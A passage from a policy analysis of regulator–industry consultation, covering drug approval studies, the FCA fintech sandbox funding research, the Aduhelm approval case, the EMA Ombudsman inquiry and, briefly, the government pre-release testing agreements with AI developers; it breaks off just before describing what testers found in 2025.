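The way the companies saved time is less reassuring. Their trials were no smaller, but phase 3 trials of breakthrough drugs were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. Both precautions guard against bias. Companies can have good reasons to drop them. Advanced tumours rarely shrink on their own, so a comparison group may add little, and dying patients may refuse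 to risk a placebo. Still, the trials became less rigorous by the usual measures, although consultation might be expected to let officials talk companies into more rigorous ones.

### Harm after approval

The same study includes the most direct test of safety. Chandra and colleagues counted the side-effect reports that reached the FDA in the first two to six months after each drug's approval. Because a breakthrough drug may attract more patients, they divided these counts by the drug's use, estimated from prescriptions in a large American insurance database. Total reports rose for breakthrough drugs, but the economists detected no increase in reports per user and concluded that they could rule out a rise of more than 20%.

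That is useful evidence that faster development did not bring a large, immediate increase in harm, but weaker evidence about slower or rarer harms. Six months is too short for many cancers or heart problems to appear, and the FDA's system depends on companies, doctors, lawyers and patients choosing to file reports. The economists measured use from pharmacy claims alone, which may miss patients who receive a drug by infusion in hospital, as many cancer patients do. Side-effect counts also cannot show whether a drug works, and unblinded trials make it more likely that an ineffective drug will be approved.

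Supporters of consultation predict that products developed with a regulator's help will do less harm than they otherwise would. Chandra and colleagues did not find a reduction in harm. They were testing whether speed made products less safe, and they detected no such effect.

There is even less evidence on ordinary consultation. It is plausible that EMA scientific advice and the FDA's routine meetings with companies make medicines safer, but no published study appears to have tested this by looking at injuries, new safety warnings or withdrawals after approval.

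Approval cannot replace such a test. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* notes that trials before approval often miss rare or delayed harms because they are fairly small and short and enrol selected patients. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients have only about a one in four chance of including a single case, and one case would not be enough to show that the drug caused the harm. An adviser could reduce the problem by asking for longer follow-up, more elderly patients or close monitoring after release. Hofer and colleagues did not score whether companies followed such advice.

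Researchers now have some of the data they would need to test whether following advice makes medicines safer. Since 2019 the EMA's public reports have recorded whether companies followed its advice, and researchers could track those medicines for several years after approval. The main obstacle is the small number of medicines. If 20% of medicines received a serious new warning when the company ignored the advice, and 15% when it followed it, a study would need about 900 medicines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hofer and colleagues had 88 in one group and 30 in the other, and some of those never reached the market.

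Counting milder warnings would give researchers more events to study, but the results would be harder to interpret. A company careful enough to follow the agency's advice may also search more thoroughly for side effects once its drug is on sale, and so end up with more warnings on the label than a careless company.

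## Whether regulatory sandboxes help new firms enter

Studies of drug approvals cannot show whether consultation helps new firms enter a market, because they start with companies that have already brought a product to the regulator. Financial sandboxes offer better evidence. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, opened the first one partly to attract investment to young firms, and two teams of economists have tracked the firms that took part.

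### Who gets in

Most applicants do not get a place. The FCA's *Reference Case Number* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives these figures:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First seven cohorts, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| Year to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

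The latest rate may rise slightly, because the FCA may still have been deciding some cases. Even so, applications nearly tripled in a year while the number of accepted firms barely changed. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, the rate fell because applications rose and some firms used other support routes. The FCA gives priority to firms that can test soon and apply for authorisation within three months. Its most common reasons for rejecting firms from the sandbox or Innovation Pathways, its advice service for new products, were that the firm did not need the help (59%) and that the idea was not new (58%).

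According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, 87% of the firms that applied to either service in 2025 were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, and 90% were using the FCA's innovation services for the first time. Of the payments firms that applied in the services' first decade, the FCA counted 94% as new entrants and 6% as incumbents.

These percentages describe applicants, and some large banks have been accepted. HSBC and Lloyds were in the first cohort, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*. Barclays and Nationwide joined the third, according to Financial Reporter's *Barclays and Nationwide join next round of FCA's sandbox*. The FCA now wants more incumbents to apply, particularly in insurance and wholesale markets. Small firms are still the sandbox's main users, whereas at the EMA large companies used to ask for advice more often than small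 ones.

### A rise in funding after entry

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that firms raised 15% more capital after they entered the sandbox, and that their probability of raising any rose by half (for example, from 10% to 15% per quarter). Entering the sandbox also increased firms' survival rates and patenting.

The economists set out their method in an earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). They collected data on the capital that British fintechs (firms using new technology to provide financial services) raised from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. Between November 2016 and April 2019, 118 firms entered the sandbox in five cohorts.

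The economists compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. The FCA had selected both groups, so any lasting difference between admitted and ordinary firms largely cancels out. A comparison with all other fintechs could have mistaken the effects of selection for effects of the sandbox.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one firm enters the sandbox in November 2016. It raises £1 million in the two years before and £1.38 million in the two years after. A second firm, which enters in April 2019, raises £1 million and then £1.2 million over the same periods. The second firm's funding grew by 20% without the sandbox, so the ratio of the first firm's growth to the second's is 1.38 ÷ 1.2 = 1.15, a relative gain of 15%.

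In the 2020 version, the actual gain in funding was 14% to 15% over two years. Funding for early and late entrants had followed similar trends before entry, and entry dates were unrelated to the firm characteristics the economists could observe. When they compared sandbox firms with firms that never entered but matched them on age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender, they found a gain of 15.1%. The result also held when they compared how the same investor treated different firms in the same period, so a tax break that led every investor to invest more could not explain it.

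One of two reasons Cornelli and colleagues offer for the gain is that investors know too little about new firms and learn something from their admission. The gain was larger for small and young firms, which are the hardest to judge from outside, and more of the money came from first-time investors and investors outside Britain. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and had become statistically insignificant by the fourth, whereas funding should have climbed gradually if investors had been learning about the firms gradually.

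The other reason is that compliance becomes cheaper, because the firm's case officer explains the rules and helps with the authorisation paperwork. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they already knew much of what the case officer could tell them. This fits the supporters' claim that newcomers have the most to learn from a regulator.

The quick rise in funding could also reflect when firms choose to apply. A firm that plans to raise money next spring has a good reason to apply to the sandbox this autumn. Its funding would then jump just after entry even if investors ignored the sandbox. Comparing early and late entrants does not remove this problem. Similar funding trends before entry would not rule it out either, because they would not include a round that the founders had planned but not yet started.

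### A second study that found no such rise

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a different conclusion. They paired each sandbox start-up with another start-up founded in the same industry and year. In simplified form, their model is

outcome = α + β × E + γ × A + controls

E is 1 for a firm that ever enters the sandbox, and A is 1 once it has entered. β therefore measures how sandbox firms differ in general from the firms they are paired with, which the economists call screening. γ measures what changes after entry, which they call momentum.

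| | Comparison firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Chance of raising capital in a quarter | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average capital raised per quarter | £722,000 | £402,000 | £325,000 |

Sandbox firms employed more people than their pairs and were more likely to raise money, but both things were already true before they entered. None of the changes after entry was statistically significant. (A few very large deals probably explain the high average for the comparison firms.)

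The small sample, with only 38 sandbox firms in the funding analysis, probably doesn't fully explain why the study found no increase in funding. A firm's chance of raising money fell by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six. The 50% rise that Cornelli and colleagues found would be nearly ten points from a starting rate of 19.6%, which is outside that range.

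Hellmann and colleagues also compared early entrants with later ones, as Cornelli and colleagues did, and still found no gain. They think part of the disagreement may come from the two studies' models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics, while Hellmann and colleagues only controlled for those characteristics. The samples also differ, because Hellmann and colleagues excluded firms that were more than seven years old when they entered.

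### What the FCA's choices do to both results

Most of the screening effect that Hellmann and colleagues found could come from the FCA's entry criteria and from stronger firms being keener to apply. Their method may understate the difference between sandbox firms and comparison firms, because the comparison firms came from a database of high-growth start-ups, which a firm can enter by, for example, receiving an equity investment. Sandbox firms did not have to be in the database.

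Cornelli and colleagues' main comparison is less prone to selection bias, because every firm in it was admitted at some point. But its result applies only to the kind of firm the FCA picks, so it cannot show how much the sandbox would help the 90% of applicants who do not currently get in, some of whom had no new idea to test.

Neither study compared admitted firms with rejected applicants, which would have controlled for the decision to apply. The FCA has the names of both groups. For the first seven cohorts, researchers could use 166 accepted applications and 335 others, and the most useful comparison would be between firms that narrowly got in and those that narrowly missed.

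Admission to a sandbox probably helps some young firms raise money sooner, but the size of the effect is in serious doubt. The sandbox seems to have mattered a great deal to some individual firms. Globacap, which built a platform for smaller businesses to raise capital, told the FCA that it could not have tried out its service without the sandbox.

### Endorsement, and the firms left outside

A sandbox can help the firms it admits without helping new firms in general. In a Deloitte survey reported by FF News, some sandbox firms described admission as a "badge of honour" and thought it made them more credible to customers and investors. The FCA advertises in its tenth-anniversary report that sandbox firms are 50% more likely than their peers to raise funding. That gives investors a reason to treat admission as a recommendation, although Deloitte noted that the FCA insists it does not pick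 winners.

Admitting some firms to a sandbox can make investors more doubtful of the rest. Suppose 100 start-ups apply, 50 of them are sound, and investors cannot tell which. If the FCA admits 30, of which 24 are sound, investors who know these figures will give an admitted firm an 80% chance of being sound. Of the 70 firms left out, 26 are sound, so the chance that any one of them is sound drops from 50% to 37%.

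In practice, investors see only the names of admitted firms, so they cannot tell a rejected firm from one that never applied. Any doubt therefore applies to all start-ups outside the sandbox, but only slightly to each. The doubt is also weaker when the sandbox is very selective. If the FCA admitted only ten of 100 firms, and eight of the ten were sound, the chance that one of the other 90 was sound would fall only from 50% to 47%.

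The 15% gain is measured against similar firms outside the sandbox, so it could partly reflect harm to them. For example, two similar firms might each have raised £1 million without the sandbox. If the one admitted raises £1.1 million and the other £960,000, the gap is about 15%, but part of it is money that moved from one firm to the other. The arrival of foreign investors suggests that some of the capital was new to Britain, though it does not show how much.

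Hellmann and colleagues counted new high-growth start-ups outside the sandbox in 23 industries from 2015 to 2020. When a firm entered the sandbox, more of these start-ups were founded in its industry both two and three quarters later. In a similar analysis of 18 industries, more firms outside the sandbox raised capital four quarters later.

This is the best evidence that a sandbox can help entrants in general, and it counts against the fear that admission mainly takes money from everyone else. The economists suggest that firms copy regulatory solutions. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, for example, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. (Whether a quiz protects investors well enough is another matter, and the study did not examine it.)

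The finding is uncertain, however. The economists tested nine quarters for each of the two outcomes, which would produce about one significant result at the 5% level by chance alone, and they found two, plus a weaker one. The FCA may also admit firms from industries that are about to boom, in which case the number of outsiders would have grown anyway.

Comparisons between countries are less encouraging. *Shopping for Convenience?* (Ojeda Plasencia, 2023), a master's thesis on the European Economic Area, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and fintechs' equity funding from 2013 to 2021. One thesis is weak evidence, and a sandbox that admits a few dozen firms a year would hardly show up in national funding totals.

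Even if outsiders do lose funding to sandbox firms, most of the losers would be other start-ups, which is not quite the entrenchment that critics have in mind. Incumbents would gain a lasting advantage only if the sandbox reduced the total number of entrants or if incumbents used it more effectively themselves, and neither funding study found either effect. The studies also didn't measure market shares, so they cannot show whether better-funded entrants took customers from the banks.

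### Whether customers are safer

Both studies are about business success. In 2020 Cornelli and colleagues thought the sandbox was too new to judge its effects on consumers or financial stability, and their 2024 version highlights funding, survival and patents. Hellmann and colleagues measured company size, funding and entry. A firm's survival matters a little to its customers, who may have trouble recovering money if it fails, but a firm can also survive by selling them bad products.

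The FCA imposes safeguards on each test, including regular reports from the firm. In one case it has published, Count Finance, whose app gives fully automated financial advice, tested the accuracy and reliability of its algorithm, along with its internal controls and reporting, while serving real customers. The FCA says the test helped the firm refine its approach, but gives no figures for bad advice or customers' losses.

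Refusals might protect customers as well. The FCA often rejects "buy now, pay later" products whose benefits to consumers are unclear. It also often rejects proposals to sell digital shares in an asset if the firm has no suitable way to test them. But a rejected firm can still apply for authorisation by the ordinary route, so a refusal does not by itself keep a product off the market.

By the end of 2023, only 44% of the wholesale finance firms that the FCA had accepted into the sandbox had tested their product. Among firms that wanted to issue digital shares in investment funds, the figure was 25%. The firms that hadn't tested may have received useful advice, but nobody learned how their products worked with real customers.

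Sandbox tests can also influence the rules. The FCA has a group of sandbox firms testing stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, and intends to use the results to inform policy for its new cryptoasset regime. This could plausibly improve safety, but knowing that a test took place does not tell us which rule it changed or whether the change protected anyone.

Nobody appears to have published a proper comparison of complaints, compensation and enforcement action at sandbox firms and at similar firms that took the ordinary route, allowing for the number of customers. The evidence that sandboxes raise safety standards is therefore weaker than the evidence for medicines, where researchers have at least counted side effects.

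### AI sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm CMS, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 August 2027. It is unclear how many sandboxes already operate. The Act requires the AI Office, the EU body that helps to enforce it, to keep a public list of planned and existing ones.

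According to *AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, an online compliance guide, small firms get priority in these sandboxes and should not have to pay. The 2026 regulation also allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox, with priority for small firms and "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized firm.

That second priority may not help most start-ups much. The AI Office's sandbox would mainly cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. Few small firms make such models. A start-up that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

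*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* sets out the legal benefits of taking part, according to the consolidated text on ai-act-law.eu. If a firm keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities will not fine it for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for damage it does to others. It also receives an exit report on the tests and their results. Bodies that later check the product must take this report "positively into account" and speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent.

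The FCA's endorsement helps a firm only by influencing what investors and customers believe. An exit report would also influence the authorities that decide whether an AI system complies with the law. This could get an entrant to market sooner, but it would equally help an incumbent admitted to the sandbox, so which firms authorities admit first may matter more than whether admission is free.

The Act requires more evidence on safety than the FCA has published. Authorities must make sure that firms deal adequately with any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and they can stop a test if no effective remedy exists. Starting one year after a sandbox opens, they must report annually on its results, including incidents and lessons learned, and publish the report or extracts from it. Individual exit reports become public only if both the firm and the authority agree, so rivals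 may see the general lessons without seeing the answers a particular firm received.

### The FCA's live testing of AI

Britain has no equivalent duty to open AI sandboxes, but the FCA has created two AI schemes. The Supercharged Sandbox offers firms data, software and Nvidia computing power for early experiments. It supported 23 firms in its first cohort, from 132 applications. The FCA described AI Live Testing as a scheme for firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical help.

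The FCA (2025) planned two live-testing cohorts of about five to ten firms each. The FCA (2026) listed seven firms in the first and eight in the second. Large established firms took at least seven of the 15 places. NatWest and Santander were in the first cohort, Barclays, Experian and UBS were in the second, and Scottish Widows, part of Lloyds Banking Group, was in both.

This group is very different from the tiny start-ups that apply to the ordinary sandbox. Large banks have a good safety argument for being included, because a faulty AI system at one of them could harm millions of customers. But their inclusion also means the FCA learns about AI in live use mostly from incumbents, whose methods may suit firms with big compliance departments.

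Other firms can already read some of what the FCA has learned. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from both schemes and from its ordinary supervision. The guidance concentrates on the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and keeping services running, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA does not plan separate rules for AI, so the examples are meant to help firms work out how the existing rules apply.

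The second cohort was still testing when the guidance came out. Its tests should finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA has promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. If the evaluation includes the number of errors, complaints and customer losses during the tests, it will be better evidence on safety than anything the original sandbox has produced in ten years.

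## How private advice becomes a public standard, and how closeness can weaken one

The FCA published some of what it learned from its AI schemes as examples of good and poor practice. Medicines regulators can go further by turning one applicant's question into a standard that every company can use.

### A kidney scan that any company can use

The EMA calls its procedure for this "qualification". A company, university or consortium asks the agency to accept a new method, such as a blood test or a scan, for use in drug trials, and submits the supporting data. If the evidence is too weak, the applicant gets confidential advice on what to collect next. If it is strong enough, the agency publishes a draft, invites comments, and then issues a qualification opinion that states what anyone may use the method for.

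One of these opinions concerns polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts enlarge the kidneys and slowly destroy them. Kidney function can stay near normal for decades, so a trial that enrols every kind of patient may show little in three or four years. Patients whose kidneys are large for their age tend to get worse sooner, but proving this took more records than one company was likely to have. A consortium led by the Critical Path Institute, an American non-profit, pooled data from patient registries at American medical centres and from long-running studies. In 2015 the EMA accepted total kidney volume, combined with age and kidney function, as a way to identify patients likely to decline.

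Suppose the kidney company's drug treats this disease, and its trial needs 200 patients whose kidneys get markedly worse (the figures here are invented). If 10% of ordinary patients worsen that much during the trial, the company has to enrol 2,000 people. It could enrol only 800 by choosing patients with large kidneys, if 25% of them worsen that much. The founders can cite the opinion to justify the smaller trial, even though they didn't pay for the data or consult the agency.

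The opinion lets companies choose patients by kidney volume, but it does not accept a smaller kidney as proof that a drug works. It also depended on people willing to share their data. A company that owned enough data to prove the point by itself would have had little reason to let its competitors benefit.

### Five stents before the rules

FDA guidance can grow out of a series of applications instead. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, gives the example of drug-eluting stents, small metal tubes that hold a heart artery open and release a medicine to stop it narrowing again. When the FDA received the first application in 2002, it had no published criteria for them, so each company had to work out which tests to run and FDA staff had to decide how to interpret the results. By the time the agency published its criteria in 2008, it had received applications for five of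 these stents and approved four.

The first applicants therefore bore much of the burden of educating the FDA, and the next company could read the resulting criteria for free. Stern does not trace each criterion to the application that prompted it, but the agency must have learned a good deal from five reviews about what to ask for.

A company that has to guess the criteria can be badly wrong. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular believed it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

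### What the first firm pays

Stern, an economist, compared review times for high-risk medical devices over three decades. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports that the first device of a type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. A delay of that length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a device to market and is equal to roughly a fifth of the time that a first device could expect to have the market to itself.

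Carpenter and colleagues had found the opposite for drugs, where later entrants waited longer for approval. Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly alike and the FDA has regulated them for a century, so a company with a new kind of drug still knows what sort of trials to run. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the law leaves open what counts as adequate evidence for each.

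Stern tested whether unfamiliar technology explained the delay. This was possible because the FDA sometimes creates a new category for a device it already understands. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984, and from 1997 it put some redesigned versions in new categories. Among 183 heart devices, those that were first in an official category waited five to seven months longer than the others, even after Stern accounted for whether the technology was new. New technology itself made no detectable difference to the wait.

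This test is too weak to support Stern's conclusion that novelty hardly matters. It compared only eight broad kinds of device, so very few products were technologically first, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an extra delay of nine months.

Evidence on written criteria is more useful for comparing private dialogue with public rules. Stern studied four occasions when the FDA published criteria for a type of heart device after approving several devices of that type.

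| Type of device | Average review before guidance | Average review after guidance | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug-eluting stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Intravascular stents | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Catheter ablation devices | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, and the FDA chose when to write it. If it wrote criteria once it knew a device well, reviews might have sped up even without them. Stern therefore compared each device with two similar ones that had no guidance, matching partly on how many applications of that type the FDA had already seen. The estimated reduction in review time was still 6.1 months, or 41%. Matching can't remove every difference between the devices that got guidance and those that didn't, but the effect is large and is in the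 same direction in all four groups.

These results complicate the critics' claim that incumbents keep the regulator's private answers to themselves. The second company to apply did better than the first even where the FDA had published nothing, so some of what the agency learned from the first company must have reached its rivals through the agency's staff. Later applicants gained further when the FDA did publish.

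Companies may expect to benefit in this way. In a separate analysis of 110 FDA advisory meetings, Stern found that outside experts with financial conflicts of interest were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new device. The difference came from experts with ties to one company voting for its competitors' products. One reading is that they were making it easier for that company to get a later product approved. Stern found no such difference for drugs.

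Private dialogue can help a regulator write public rules, because it cannot write sensible criteria for a product it has never seen. Stern recommends that companies talk to the FDA very early, so that it can develop standards before the first application arrives.

The regulator still has to decide when to publish its criteria. If the stent criteria had appeared after the second application instead of the fifth, and each of the next three applicants had saved 6.1 months, they would have saved about 18 months in total. Until criteria are published, companies cannot design products to meet them, which is also the objection to the White House's unpublished framework for AI. But criteria based on two stents might miss a fault that shows up only after years in the body.

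Guidance can also become a rule that no company dares to depart from. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, recommends treating guidance as a "safe harbour". A company that followed it would know it was compliant, and a company with an unusual product could take another approach and discuss it with the regulator before launch. That would suit small firms with unusual products, if they could get the regulator's time.

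### Small firms and first devices

Stern expected firms that were short of money to avoid being the first to introduce a new type of device. Stern counted a firm as short of money if it was privately held, had revenues of no more than $500 million a year and did not belong to a larger company. Depending on how strictly Stern applied this definition, such firms made up 7% to 17% of the companies that introduced the first heart device of its type, and 14% to 23% of those that followed.

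The gap is in the expected direction, but it is not statistically significant at the 5% level in any of the three versions. Poorer firms may also hold back for reasons unrelated to the FDA, such as the cost of teaching surgeons to use a new kind of device.

There is better evidence that approval requirements in general burden small firms. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied occasions when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of device but not others. New technologies increased in number and quality where the rules were loosened, with particularly strong gains among small and inexperienced firms. But loosening a rule is different from writing it down clearly, so this shows only that small firms respond when approval gets easier.

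Shorter reviews may also leave patients less safe. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of adverse events. This is only a correlation, and popular devices may get both quicker reviews and more reports. But neither study shows that the months saved by guidance caused no harm to patients.

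### Aduhelm

Close consultation can also lead a regulator to depart from a standard it has already published. Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug made by the American company Biogen, is an unusually well-documented case. Staff of two House committees, Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, reviewed more than 500,000 pages of company and FDA documents for their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

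Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, clears amyloid plaque, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both phase 3 trials of the drug because an independent committee had found that they were unlikely to show a benefit. Two months later Biogen's head of research described some of the results to Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal Type C meeting. At that meeting in June, the FDA called the data incomplete, complicated and partly contradictory, and the agency and Biogen agreed to analyse them together.

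Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. At least 66 of them have no official record. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the joint working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency.

Some FDA statisticians were unconvinced. In September 2019 one of them told colleagues that the drug had not met the standard of substantial evidence that it worked. From about October the working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

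The next step was a meeting of outside advisers. A company and the FDA normally write separate briefing documents for such a meeting so that the advisers can compare them. The FDA's cancer office had sometimes used a joint document when everyone broadly agreed. The neuroscience office wrote one with Biogen even though colleagues elsewhere in the FDA disagreed, and Biogen saw the FDA's responses in draft. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's part of the document. The statisticians got the draft two or three days before their comments were due.

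None of the 11 advisers recommended approval when they met in November 2020. In April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also took an unfavourable view. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, a route that accepts an indirect sign of benefit, in this case the reduction in plaque, and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterwards.

Dunn had told the outside advisers in November that the FDA was not using plaque in this way. In its 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, the agency had also said that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for doing so. The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021 without consulting the advisers again and over the objection of its head of biostatistics. Three of the advisers resigned. The FDA later explained that it had relied on data from three plaque-clearing drugs, including Aduhelm, and that some of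 these data had not been available in November.

A competitor that had planned its trials around the 2018 guidance would have assumed that a drug could not win approval by clearing plaque. Biogen learned in a meeting that it could, five weeks before the public did. Critics of private consultation worry about this kind of advantage, although Biogen gained little from it in the end.

The early consultation also produced a looser standard for who could take the drug than Biogen's own evidence could support. Both trials had enrolled only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In June 2020 the FDA suggested that Biogen draft a label covering Alzheimer's disease in general. Biogen's staff worried that nobody knew how safe the drug was for sicker patients, but the company does not appear to have raised this with the FDA. The first label covered everyone with the disease. The FDA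 narrowed it a month later, after public criticism, when patients could already get the drug.

The FDA had meanwhile reviewed its own conduct after complaints from the campaign group Public Citizen. It found that the contacts before the application were appropriate, given patients' urgent need for treatments, but that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects". It also concluded that a joint document had been the wrong choice when its reviewers disagreed.

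The congressional staff were harsher when they reported in December 2022. They recommended that the FDA record every substantive contact with a company, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its Alzheimer's guidance. The FDA replied, in a statement reported by Fortune (2022), that "It is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies". But it also told ABC News, according to Good Morning America, that it had already begun making changes in line with the recommendations.

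By then the drug had failed commercially. Biogen had hoped for as much as $18 billion a year, but several large hospitals and insurers refused to use or pay for the drug. It earned $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen withdrew its European application the same month and soon afterwards cut most of its commercial support. In January 2024 it announced that it would give up Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial, which was meant to test whether the drug helped patients.

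The case shows that a regulator can lose track of its dealings with a company, shut out its own sceptics and depart from its published guidance, while both sides maintain that they behaved properly. It is much harder to show that the meetings caused the approval, because patients had few options, and in Carpenter's model that alone makes a regulator decide faster.

The FDA may have been right about plaque. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that lecanemab, another plaque-clearing drug, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. But two months later, a similar drug from Roche failed in two trials.

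One case also cannot show how often this happens. Congress investigated Aduhelm because the approval looked wrong, and close collaborations that end in a sound decision rarely attract an inquiry. A proper test would compare how often the FDA overrules its statisticians after many meetings with a company and after few. Researchers would need complete records of those meetings, which the FDA lacked for Aduhelm.

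### The Ombudsman's inquiry in Europe

In July 2017, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the same danger at the EMA, on her own initiative. The agency argued that the law requires it to offer early contacts with developers, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Argues Pre-Submission Activities Under Ombudsman's Radar Are A Legal Requirement*. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the inquiry in its submission *Shedding light on EMA interactions with companies before a medicine gets approved* (2019), but accepted that these contacts give developers a chance to get guidance.

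The Ombudsman worried more about experts' loyalty to their own advice than about friendliness. That loyalty could favour a company that followed the advice. It could also hurt a company that ignored it, even for good reasons, which may partly explain why such companies do worse at the EMA.

At the time, about a fifth of the working party that drafts the advice also sat on the committee that judges medicines. The EMA told the Ombudsman that having advised on a medicine was "not necessarily" a factor when the committee chose its lead assessors. She wanted the committee to always consider it. She also asked for advisers and assessors to be separate as far as possible, and suggested that the EMA publish its reasons whenever it had to appoint a leading adviser as an assessor.

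She asked the EMA to attach a detailed log of its early contacts to its public report on each medicine, including the names of the experts involved. Many academics and campaigners had wanted the EMA to publish the advice itself, but she did not ask for that. Such a log would have exposed the gaps in the FDA's records on Aduhelm, but it would do little to help a small company find out what the EMA had told its competitors.

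The EMA made some concessions while the inquiry was still open. In June 2018 it began including details of its advice in reports on medicines in PRIME, its scheme of extra support for promising drugs, and in January 2019 it extended this to all new medicines. It agreed to explain why it sometimes chose a former adviser as an assessor. It was willing in principle to name the advisers, though perhaps not in controversial areas such as animal testing. But it refused to name its own staff, to protect them from outside pressure.

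The Ombudsman closed the case in July 2019 with suggestions and no findings of wrongdoing. According to a note on the case from that November, the inquiry made the European Medicines Agency's assessment of new medicines more transparent and objective.

Efforts to publish advice have progressed further than efforts to separate advisers from assessors. Nurminen and Kallio's 2023 account suggests that the same person could still advise on a medicine and later assess it. This should have become easier to avoid, because the working party has grown since 2019, when it had only 24 members.

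The Aduhelm case suggests that assigning different people to advise and to assess is not enough. The FDA had reviewers outside the collaboration, but they saw the key document late and their objections did not prevail. Independent assessors protect the standard only if they see the same evidence as the advisers, early enough to challenge it, and if their disagreement reaches whoever makes the decision.

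Publishing the advice itself would do more for entrants. Companies' main objection is that competitors would learn their plans. This objection is much weaker once a medicine is on sale. It is also weaker for abandoned drugs, unless the company hopes to revive them or is using the same approach elsewhere. Advice on abandoned drugs could be especially valuable to a newcomer, which might otherwise spend years on a trial design that the EMA has already told another company will not work.

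## What government testing of AI models has changed

Governments have tested AI models for only about three years, mostly with a handful of developers, so researchers have far less to study than the hundreds of past applications available for medicines. No published study appears to have compared models that governments tested with models they did not. The evidence consists of individual cases, and the developer is the main source for most of them. Any of four results would count as a change: testers find a fault, the developer fixes it, somebody delays or limits a release, or a standard changes for developers in general.

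### From promises to agreements

In 2023 leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and that November Britain founded its testing institute. The first formal US agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, followed on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the American institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

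Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, and the tests matter now mainly because they showed that two governments could share the work.

By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated these two agreements, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing in both countries. The British agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to date because neither company's account gives the day it signed.

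The purpose of the American agreements has narrowed since 2024, when it was safety in general. NIST described the 2026 agreements in terms of national security and listed understanding "the state of international AI competition" among their aims. Testers with that brief will check whether models help with hacking or weapons, but are less likely to notice that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

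Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing period, a duty to wait for the results or a duty to act on them.

### What testers found in 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes.

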